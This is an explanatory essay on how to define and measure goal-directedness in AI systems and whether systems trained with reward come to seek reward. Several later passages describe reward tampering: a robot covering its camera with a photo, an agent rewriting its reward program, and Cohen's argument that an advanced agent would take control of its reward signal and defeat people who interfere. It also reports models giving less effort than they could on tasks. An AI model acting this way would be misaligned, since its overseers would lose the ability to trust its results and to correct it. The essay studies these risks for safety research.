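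She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she primarily wrote, lists conditions for it to make a system change itself. The system has to detect the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to matter, see them as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Many systems will fail at least one condition. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many of us still make the inconsistent choices described in the Allais paradox.

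Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, sees a deeper problem. Grace's reply requires preferences to exist inside a system, separately from its behaviour. But she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Someone who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers, even though one could prove theorems about health points and they might help a doctor decide whom to treat first. He thinks utility is similarly unhelpful for understanding what goes on inside an AI system.

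Grace gives an example of an inner difference behind identical behaviour. Two couples sit in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. The example makes it plausible that inner conflict is real and affects what happens later. It works because we already know what it is for a person to want to go to the sea, and Ngo objects that we have no comparable account for machines. So the force Grace describes probably exists in systems that already have something like preferences, but we cannot use it to identify those systems.

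### Are there any coherence theorems?

Supporters of the argument often describe its first step as a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that the theorems they cite establish something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, and it doesn't concern losing money. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated policies (those that another policy never does worse than and sometimes beats), but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

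The remaining argument uses money pumps, which also need assumptions. Thornley focuses on completeness, partly because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume it. Thornley's example is a person who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. She is not indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg does not make her prefer it.

Someone could try to exploit her by offering two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, which she can do because she prefers neither. She then swaps the album for the egg alone, again without acting against any preference, and has lost a dollar. But she didn't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Since she turned down the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the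 album. He argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, this policy protects her from every such pump without making her act against any preference.

Gustafsson would object to her reasons. He assumes that which choices are rational depends only on the options still open, whereas she refuses the egg because of an option she no longer has. If he is right, her policy is irrational in some way. That would matter a great deal for a theory of rationality but less for a forecast about AI, since a designer could give a machine this policy even if it is irrational. Other critics complain that Thornley's title is misleading, because the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. He can accept that they are coherence theorems, because the first step of the argument he disputes remains unproved whatever we call them.

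Thornley's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is compatible with Shah's claim that everything can, because Thornley's is about preferences and Shah's is about choices. No utility function can represent the woman's finding the egg and the album incomparable. But an observer who sees only that she took the album and then refused the egg can write a utility function over histories that ranks this sequence first.

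### Limiting what counts as a reward

The obvious remedy is to let rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on how the system got there or what it did. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Entering the room on the left gives a reward of x, entering the room on the right gives a reward of y, and either way the robot returns to the junction at the next step. If W is the value of everything that follows and γ is the discount factor, turning left is worth x + γW and turning right is worth y + γW. If x and y differ, a maximiser always turns towards the larger reward, so a robot that sometimes goes left and sometimes right maximises a reward of this kind only if x = y.

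The claim now has some content, because behaviour could count against it. If we had good reason to think the robot valued one room more than the other, its changes of direction would show that it was not maximising. But the restriction leaves two loopholes. A reward of zero for every state makes all options tie, so we have to exclude constant rewards separately. And if the robot remembers its last two turns, we can include this memory in the state. The junction then becomes four states, and a point for being there with two different turns in memory makes strict alternation the best policy. If the state includes a complete record of the past, we can again construct a reward to fit whatever the robot does.

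Gustafsson faces the same difficulty with the academic, who could protest that she does not mind paying $20 for a full professorship in general but does mind "paying $20 for one that I could have had for free". If outcomes are described that finely, her choices need not violate any axiom. Gustafsson replies that unless we limit how finely we may distinguish outcomes, any sequence of choices can count as rational. His own rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires everybody to be indifferent between them. This rule lets the axioms rule out some choices again, but it depends on an earlier judgement about which differences are worth caring about, and that judgement cannot come from the theory of maximisation.

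A restriction therefore needs some other justification, and one candidate is simplicity. For an arbitrary policy, r has to specify the right action after each of a vast number of possible histories, whereas "one point per clean tile" can be written in one line. Real machines cannot store a table of all those actions for long tasks, so their behaviour must have some shorter description.

Requiring the reward to be simple does not exclude the twitching robot, however, because "one point per twitch" is also simple. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah, proposes calling a system goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. The robot fails this test because a program that predicts it by printing "it twitches again" is shorter than one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each movement and picks the one that scores best. A good chess program usually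 passes, because it is easier to ask what would win the game than to trace the code.

Shah answers that this makes goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Some of his relatives find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. His answer works well against "the best way for you to predict it", but less well against Fernandez's other version, the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, because the length of that program does not depend on what the observer knows. A definition of goal-directedness also does not have to pick out only dangerous things, since a mouse can have goals without threatening anyone.

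Another restriction allows rewards only for eventual outcomes in the world, never for the actions themselves. This suits the worry about dangerous AI, because a system that cares about a distant result has reason to collect whatever helps bring it about. But as part of a definition of agency, it excludes too much, because agents can also care about how they act. A runner who wants to complete a marathon would not be satisfied if a taxi took her to the finishing line, and a person who refuses to lie may care more about her own honesty than about the number of lies in the world. The restriction also risks circularity. If we admit only rewards that make a system dangerous, the conclusion that reward maximisers are dangerous follows from our definition.

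The third approach uses counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the system would do in situations that have not arisen. Suppose a robot presses the left button and enters the left-hand room every day. This fits both a reward for pressing the button and a reward for being in the room. If we swap the buttons' wires, a robot maximising the room reward should switch to the other button once it discovers the change, while a robot with a fixed habit will keep pressing the old one. Similarly, a robot that maximised its lifetime total of twitches would look for a socket before its battery ran out, whereas Shah's robot just stops.

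Even if we know what a system would do in every possible history, including those that never happen, we can still write down a reward that fits its whole policy. This knowledge becomes useful if we have to choose the reward first, from part of the behaviour, and then use it to predict the rest, because the prediction can fail. For example, a reward for keeping the room at 20 degrees explains what a thermostat does with a heater, but wrongly predicts what the same thermostat does with an air conditioner.

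## Can an observer tell an agent from a mere mechanism?

An observer takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance when she guesses a system's goal from part of its behaviour, then predicts the rest by expecting it to act rationally on its beliefs and goals. She could instead take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. She can take either stance towards any system, since agents are physical things too. Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

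*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. If we suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is on the borderline, because the mechanical rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, contains a policy network that can play well by picking a move directly from the position, without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

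So on this view a system can be a good candidate for agency without looking ahead. But what helps to predict a system depends on how much the observer knows, as Shah objected with his laptop example. Several researchers have therefore tried to replace "helps to predict" with something they can calculate.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and his co-authors start with a record of a system's inputs and actions at each step. They then compare two collections of hypotheses about the system. A device hypothesis is a rule that links inputs directly to actions. An agent hypothesis is that the system has a particular goal and takes the best action for reaching it, apart from occasional errors.

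Each hypothesis gives the record a probability, and a weighted average over each collection gives the two numbers M(agent) and M(device). If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

If the agent hypotheses give the record an average probability of one in 1,000 and the device hypotheses one in 9,000, the system is an agent with probability 0.9. Because these are averages, a collection gains little from one hypothesis that fits perfectly if most of the others fit badly.

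Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses let its next move depend on its last move and on what was directly in front of it, which allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. There were only four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters moved the triangle in various ways and calculated the result:

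- When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was a device was almost 1.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours.
- When it followed the walls, it again came out as a device. One might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains its path more simply.
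- When it moved at random for 100 steps, it came out as a device with probability 0.92. Both explanations were poor, but the formula has to divide all the probability between them.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test clearly classified it as an agent if the agent hypotheses allowed occasional changes of goal, but otherwise a device hypothesis explained its path better. The test can detect only the kinds of goal included in its hypotheses.

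The result also depends on how the hypotheses are weighted. Giving shorter programs more weight is a natural choice, but any agent can be redescribed as a device that contains a planning program and a goal, so the device explanation is never longer than the agent explanation by more than the length of the planner's description. Penalising computing time as well gives such devices less weight. If agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, though, everything may start to look like an agent, so Orseau and his co-authors suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals, although nothing about the triangle determines how heavy it should be.

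### Changing what actions do

A record of behaviour can also make an accident look like a purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

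Their test therefore uses experiments instead of a record. Suppose a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse many trials to learn this. If it starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.

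To learn what the mouse wants, she then cuts the connections between its choice, its position and the cheese. If she hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If she makes its position independent of its choice, it will stop adjusting to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been adjusting because of what its choice would bring about. The procedure produces a diagram that marks each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and shows which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

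Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, two of which are demanding. One is that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, but a real mouse may fail to notice that the cheese has moved. The other is that the experimenter can change how any variable depends on the others, in a way that the agents can learn about.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone made the heater cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, while the training process is. Kenton and his co-authors regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness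 from whatever creates them. It is less helpful to someone assessing a finished product, which may be in use long after its training ended.

I find it unclear how the definition applies to a language model whose weights are fixed but which can read a notice saying that two buttons have been swapped. If it then presses the other button, it has adapted, much as a person would. But the notice is also an observation, and the model may be following the same policy as before. One could say the same of the person, so anyone applying the test has to decide which changes count as learning and which as carrying out a policy.

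### The mouse that usually goes to the cheese

The definition by Kenton and his co-authors sorts every system as either an agent or a non-agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

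The calculation needs a policy, a utility function and either a model of the environment or the ability to run policies in it. A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. So for each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and his co-authors take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible (entropy is a measure of randomness). This avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. For a single decision with n options, the score is

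average of log p(action) − log(1/n)

where p(action) is the probability that the chosen policy gave to the action the system took. With several decisions, the scores add up.

In their main example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction is then that it will do so with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm is

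0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, one could predict it with certainty, so the average logarithm would be 0 and the score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, and avoiding the cheese every time takes as much sensitivity to it as finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance.

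Rescaling the utility function does not change the score. The score is zero for a policy that chooses completely at random and for any goal that the system cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does affects its chance of getting the cheese, all its policies are equally successful. The most random of them is a coin toss, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than guessing.

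The measure also avoids the trivial result that every behaviour maximises some reward, as long as the utility function covers things other than the system's own actions. If it covers the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

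The researchers tested the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As they made its moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by letting more squares count as the goal. The best policies scored lower for the true goal, because so many other policies would also have reached it. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the search found a goal that included only those squares and was narrower than the one that had produced the behaviour.

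The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A system can also score high without adapting, as a thermostat shows. When connected to a heater, it should score very high for keeping the room near its setting. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead, the same responses take the room further from the setting, and it should score just as high for doing that, although it has not adapted.

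Calculating the score may be impractical for large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest an easier calculation that compares how likely a policy is to arise from each of two procedures. One picks a reward at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it, while the other picks a policy at random. In small artificial environments, a trained classifier could tell which procedure had produced a policy, and the most useful clue was whether the policy tended to stay in place.

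Xu and Rivera extended the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on feedback about a single word fragment in each text and others on feedback about every fragment. A classifier could distinguish these copies by their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This is evidence about how a model was trained, and it would be evidence of goal-directedness only if models with sparser feedback are more goal-directed, which the experiment assumes.

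### How hard do language models try?

A system that does badly at a task may be incapable of it, or it may be capable and not make much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

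(actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 5, 7 and 9 cm high. Choosing at random gives an average of 14 cm. If the model could average 15.8 cm by using its full ability to measure blocks, but averages only 15.2 cm, it scores (15.2 − 14)/(15.8 − 14), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly but fully uses the ability it has would score 1.

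Everitt and colleagues measured what a model is capable of by giving it each part of the task separately. In the tower task, they first asked it to estimate the height of a single block. Each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the height, but the model could measure any number of times. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made the same errors as the model and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

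In the first of three other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and an excerpt from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The third combined building with measuring. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

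Most models did not make full use of their capabilities, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers they were told to build, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

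The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers counted how often a model measured a single block, and when they made a tower collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it remained well below its full capability.

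These results depend on the assumption that models try hard on the separate parts. If a model is also careless when measuring a single block, the researchers will underestimate its capability and its score will be too high. The researchers left out reasoning models, because they often made up the environment's replies, and the eight models tested are now old, so the study provides little evidence about current systems.

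It also captures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and his co-authors point out that a model trained to keep its answers short may have a reason to stop measuring. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has no goals. It may be pursuing a different one, which would matter more to someone worried about AI systems with goals of their own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language-model agent navigating to a goal on a grid and compares its moves with the best possible ones. The agent's performance depended on the grid's difficulty, but held up when the researchers changed the grid without changing its difficulty. They also found a rough map inside the model of where the agent and the goal were, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. They conclude that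 behaviour alone is not enough to characterise how agents pursue their objectives.

### Missing cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either method can measure goals objectively. They begin with variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that searches everywhere does no better than one that wanders at random. The same is true if a stone, which cannot move, replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and his co-authors can answer that their score is zero in all these cases. But as Rajcic and Søgaard observe about the missing cheese, zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get. A score of zero therefore can't show that the mouse doesn't want cheese.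 Someone who spends an hour looking for keys that are not in the house has a goal, even though nothing she does there could achieve it.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and his co-authors might cope better because it accounts for the agent's capabilities. I doubt it helps here, because the formula divides by zero if full capability and random choice lead to the same result.

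They also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by swapping the cheese for a different kind or for bread, but she can always add another condition to the goal that she hasn't tested. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know exactly what the mouse wants, though less of a problem for someone who only has to decide whether to leave cheese within its reach.

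A second mouse creates a different difficulty. If both want the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's policy, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This objection applies mainly to the score by MacDermott and his co-authors, which measures one system in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. *Discovering Agents* allows for several agents, but it assumes they all respond perfectly, which is even less realistic when they have to outguess each other.

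Looking inside a system may not show whether it is an agent either, because the same goal can take very different physical forms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Classifiers given the networks' internal numbers did no better than chance at telling which task each network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals are not directly encoded in networks. The evidence is weak, because the networks only sorted points and did not act on anything, and a different classifier might have succeeded.

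### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

All these tests rely on some knowledge of the environment. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what happens if the observer may also choose what the system believes about its environment. They describe a system by an imagined environment and a condition for success. They call the description permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that imagined environment.

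They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. They also show that a system's behaviour is the only best one in some imagined environment if and only if that behaviour involves no chance. For any behaviour without chance, the environment can be one where the slightest departure from it makes success impossible, much like the reward given to a system for doing whatever it does. A behaviour that involves chance is a mixture of behaviours that do not, and if the mixture is best, each of them must be equally good, so the mixture cannot be the only best behaviour.

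The thermostat illustrates this freedom. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater and keeps chilling a cold room, we could say equally well that it wants the room to be cold, or that it wants 20 degrees and believes it is connected to a heater. Kenton and his co-authors avoid the second description by requiring that the system can find out about the change, but a thermostat cannot.

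In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion to this work, McGregor, timorl and Virgo question whether one can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as *Agents and Devices* tries to do, even in principle. The test in *Agents and Devices* compares how probable the behaviour is under each explanation, and a goal tailored to one behaviour would get little weight. Their theorem doesn't refute this test, which never assumed that only agents fit some goal, but it does show that the test depends on the weighting. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework cannot yet identify which descriptions are more natural or useful than others. They suspect that the answer has to do with limits on what a system can compute.

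*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden. This rules out some interpretations, because the beliefs have to fit what happens inside the machine. But even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the world. The same machine would get zero for every goal under the score by MacDermott and his co-authors.

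### Does it matter that the answer depends on the observer?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. It argues that each property earlier writers considered essential to agency also depends on a frame. In the tests described here, for example, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include its designers, whether a triangle is an agent depends on which goals we list, and the mouse's score depends on which variables we measure.

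The comparison with physics suggests that this need not be a defect. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 km/h might move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, two laboratories studying the same mouse should get the same score if they use the same variables, hypotheses and weights.

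Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but the fit depends on the system as well as the model. They allow that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if people are open about the assumptions.

Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but there are no such rules for agency. Someone who knows that a system scores 0.19 with one set of variables cannot work out its score with another. So the scores are most useful for comparing systems under the same conditions, or for following one system as its developers change it. Even then, researchers should check whether a higher score on some tasks predicts what a system does on others. The consistent ordering of the eight language models is a start, but Everitt and his co-authors say that establishing the measure would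 ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

A high score for a goal that researchers specified in advance is good evidence that a system's behaviour is organised around that goal or something closely connected with it. A low score is much harder to interpret because, as MacDermott and his co-authors warn, the measure can be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. A company that wanted to present its system as a harmless tool could honestly get a low score by testing it for the wrong goals.

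## Does a system trained with reward come to seek reward?

Reward is an obvious goal to test for in a system trained by reinforcement learning. If training with reward made a system seek reward, anyone who knew how a company had trained a model would also know something about the model's goals. The cleaning robot is a reason to doubt that training has this effect, because it learned to look for dark patches rather than points. A more capable system might work out where the points come from and seek them instead.

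### What a reward does to a network

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, change the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

Take a robot that faces a tile and either brushes it or waits, and that has a single weight, w. It brushes with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

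which is 0.5 when w is 0. If the robot brushes, the training software adds reward × (1 − p) to w. If it waits, the software subtracts reward × p. (Real methods also multiply each change by a small step size.) Suppose brushing earns one point and waiting earns nothing. The first time the robot brushes, w rises from 0 to 0.5 and the chance of brushing rises to 62%. The second time, w rises to 0.88 and the chance to 71%. When the robot waits, the reward is zero, so w stays the same.

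The reward affects only the size of each change. This network never receives the reward as an input, and deleting the reward software after training would not affect what the robot does.

Reward can still strengthen an interest in reward if the network already contains something like one. Suppose the robot has two weights, and w is the sum of those that apply. The first, d, applies when there is a dark patch in front of the robot. The second, c, applies when the robot predicts that brushing will raise the camera's count. In the training room, brushing a dark patch always raises the count, so both weights grow together, each going from 0 to 0.5 after the first rewarded brush. In a robot that cannot predict the count, only d can grow.

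A robot guided by d and one guided by c may earn exactly the same rewards until the points stop matching the dirt removed. Suppose the camera cannot see under the sofa, and a fault makes it add a point whenever the brush runs beside the window, even on a clean tile. The robot guided by d will then clean under the sofa, while the one guided by c will run its brush beside the window.

### The case against reward as the target

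The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that systems trained with reward will not primarily value reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns choices, so a reward optimiser need not represent reward explicitly.

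Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that seeing friends will be fun or that the pizza shop is nearby. Because these thoughts are about friends and pizza, the person comes to care about friends and pizza. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same bite would have strengthened that thought, and over time the person might have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

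He then imagines someone training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. He calls the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests a treat. Once the AI understands the button, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more often. An AI that cares about tidying has no reason to want that, because it would then do less tidying.

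Many people expect training to produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an AI always tidied in a blue room during training, nobody would conclude that it must want blue walls. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people mostly want other things. Some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly. A real robot would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

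In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict how the environment responds. He agrees that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would seize control of its reward, but he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit.

In a footnote to the essay, he says he thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is awkward for his argument, because the choice is close to his own test for a reward optimiser, and people are his best example of learners who did not become one. He can answer that pleasure may not be what the brain uses as reward. He also expects intelligent systems to have some interest in reward, though less than in other things.

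### When the reward is imperfect

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the policy of seeking reward. The two policies would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

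This could happen under the sofa. Training software often subtracts the average reward so far from each new reward. If the average is 0.5, brushing a dark patch that the camera cannot see earns 0 and counts as −0.5. With d and c both at 0.5, the software lowers d to about 0.31. It leaves c unchanged because the robot never predicted a point there. Each camera error shifts the balance further towards c.

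Steve Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replies that the order of events matters. In the first examples a system meets, reward may closely match the task, and the system may come to care about the task, the reward or both. If it cares about the task and already understands its situation when it reaches cases where the two differ, it may avoid them. Other features of training can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Byrnes would therefore soften Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "it won't necessarily". This version is easier to defend, because both sides agree that the outcome depends on details of the training.

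The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects to the restriction to model-free methods, because a method that does not itself plan for reward can produce a system that keeps track of reward. In his example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the experimenter stops the training and moves the reward to the other lever. A second network is trained by the same method, but has a memory and can see which pulls were rewarded. After the reward moves, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights no longer change.

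This is a good objection to the view that the training method settles the question. But it does not show that the second network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the task and the reward never conflict.

### Systems that plan for reward

Model-based systems learn to predict the outcome of each action and the reward that will follow, and choose the action with the best prediction. A cleaning robot of this kind seeks reward by design. If its model of the world includes the camera, it will tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, because that brings reward sooner than cleaning does.

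AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, go and shogi, partly works by planning for reward. It searches through possible continuations and favours moves that seem likely to win, with a bonus for moves it has explored less. But its model contains only the board, so its search can't include interfering with the computer that records its wins. Developers sometimes use a cruder form of planning for reward with language models. They generate several answers, score each with a program trained to predict people's approval, and return the highest-scoring one.

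*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines systems that could interfere with their scoring. Such a system may have an incentive to replace the program that calculates its reward with one that always returns the maximum, or to change the program's output. The paper compares this to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner inserted electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

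The agent's incentive to rewrite the program depends on how it evaluates its plans. If it evaluates them by the reward it will receive after the rewrite, rewriting scores highly. If it uses its current reward function, a plan to rewrite the program and stop cleaning scores badly, because the floor will be dirty. This resembles Turner's argument about the AI that tidies, except that here a designer would build in the preference for the current goal, whereas Turner expects training to produce it.

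### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could come to seek reward even if its designers sent it a perfectly accurate signal. Their agent has to infer its goal from what it observes, and it cannot tell from the reward whether the goal is the outcome the signal reports or the signal itself.

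In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses a magic box to explain the problem. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards are equally consistent with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

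The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the paper shows 1 while the box shows 0.4, and the agent receives 1, its reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent then gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and making sure nobody interferes.

Cohen and his co-authors reach this conclusion from six assumptions:

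1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth paying for.
3. It does not start out far more confident in the box than in the camera.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little compared with what it could gain.
5. Its possible actions include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward.
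6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that using a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The assumptions do not hold for every system. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than an explanation involving a planet, a computer and people who could alter the score, so the program would never test the more complicated explanation. The fourth can fail for a short-sighted agent. If an agent considers only the next hour, a half-hour experiment takes up half of that time.

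Cohen's interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen answered that the agent would need some signal, such as a button press, to know which rewards to ignore. It could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. However, each measure like this makes the unwanted explanation more complicated, and with enough of them the agent might stop considering it. Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

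He gives two replies to arguments like Turner's. The first uses an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to find out in the early rounds what earns points, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with the score as well as play the game. His second reply is that a system that isn't trying to get reward is unlikely to get far more of it than any person could. He thinks evolution is a poor counterexample because it is slow and responds only to what has actually happened. Contraception and sperm banks are recent, so evolution has had little time to adapt people to them, whereas a learning system with a model of the world could test its policies on imagined cases first.

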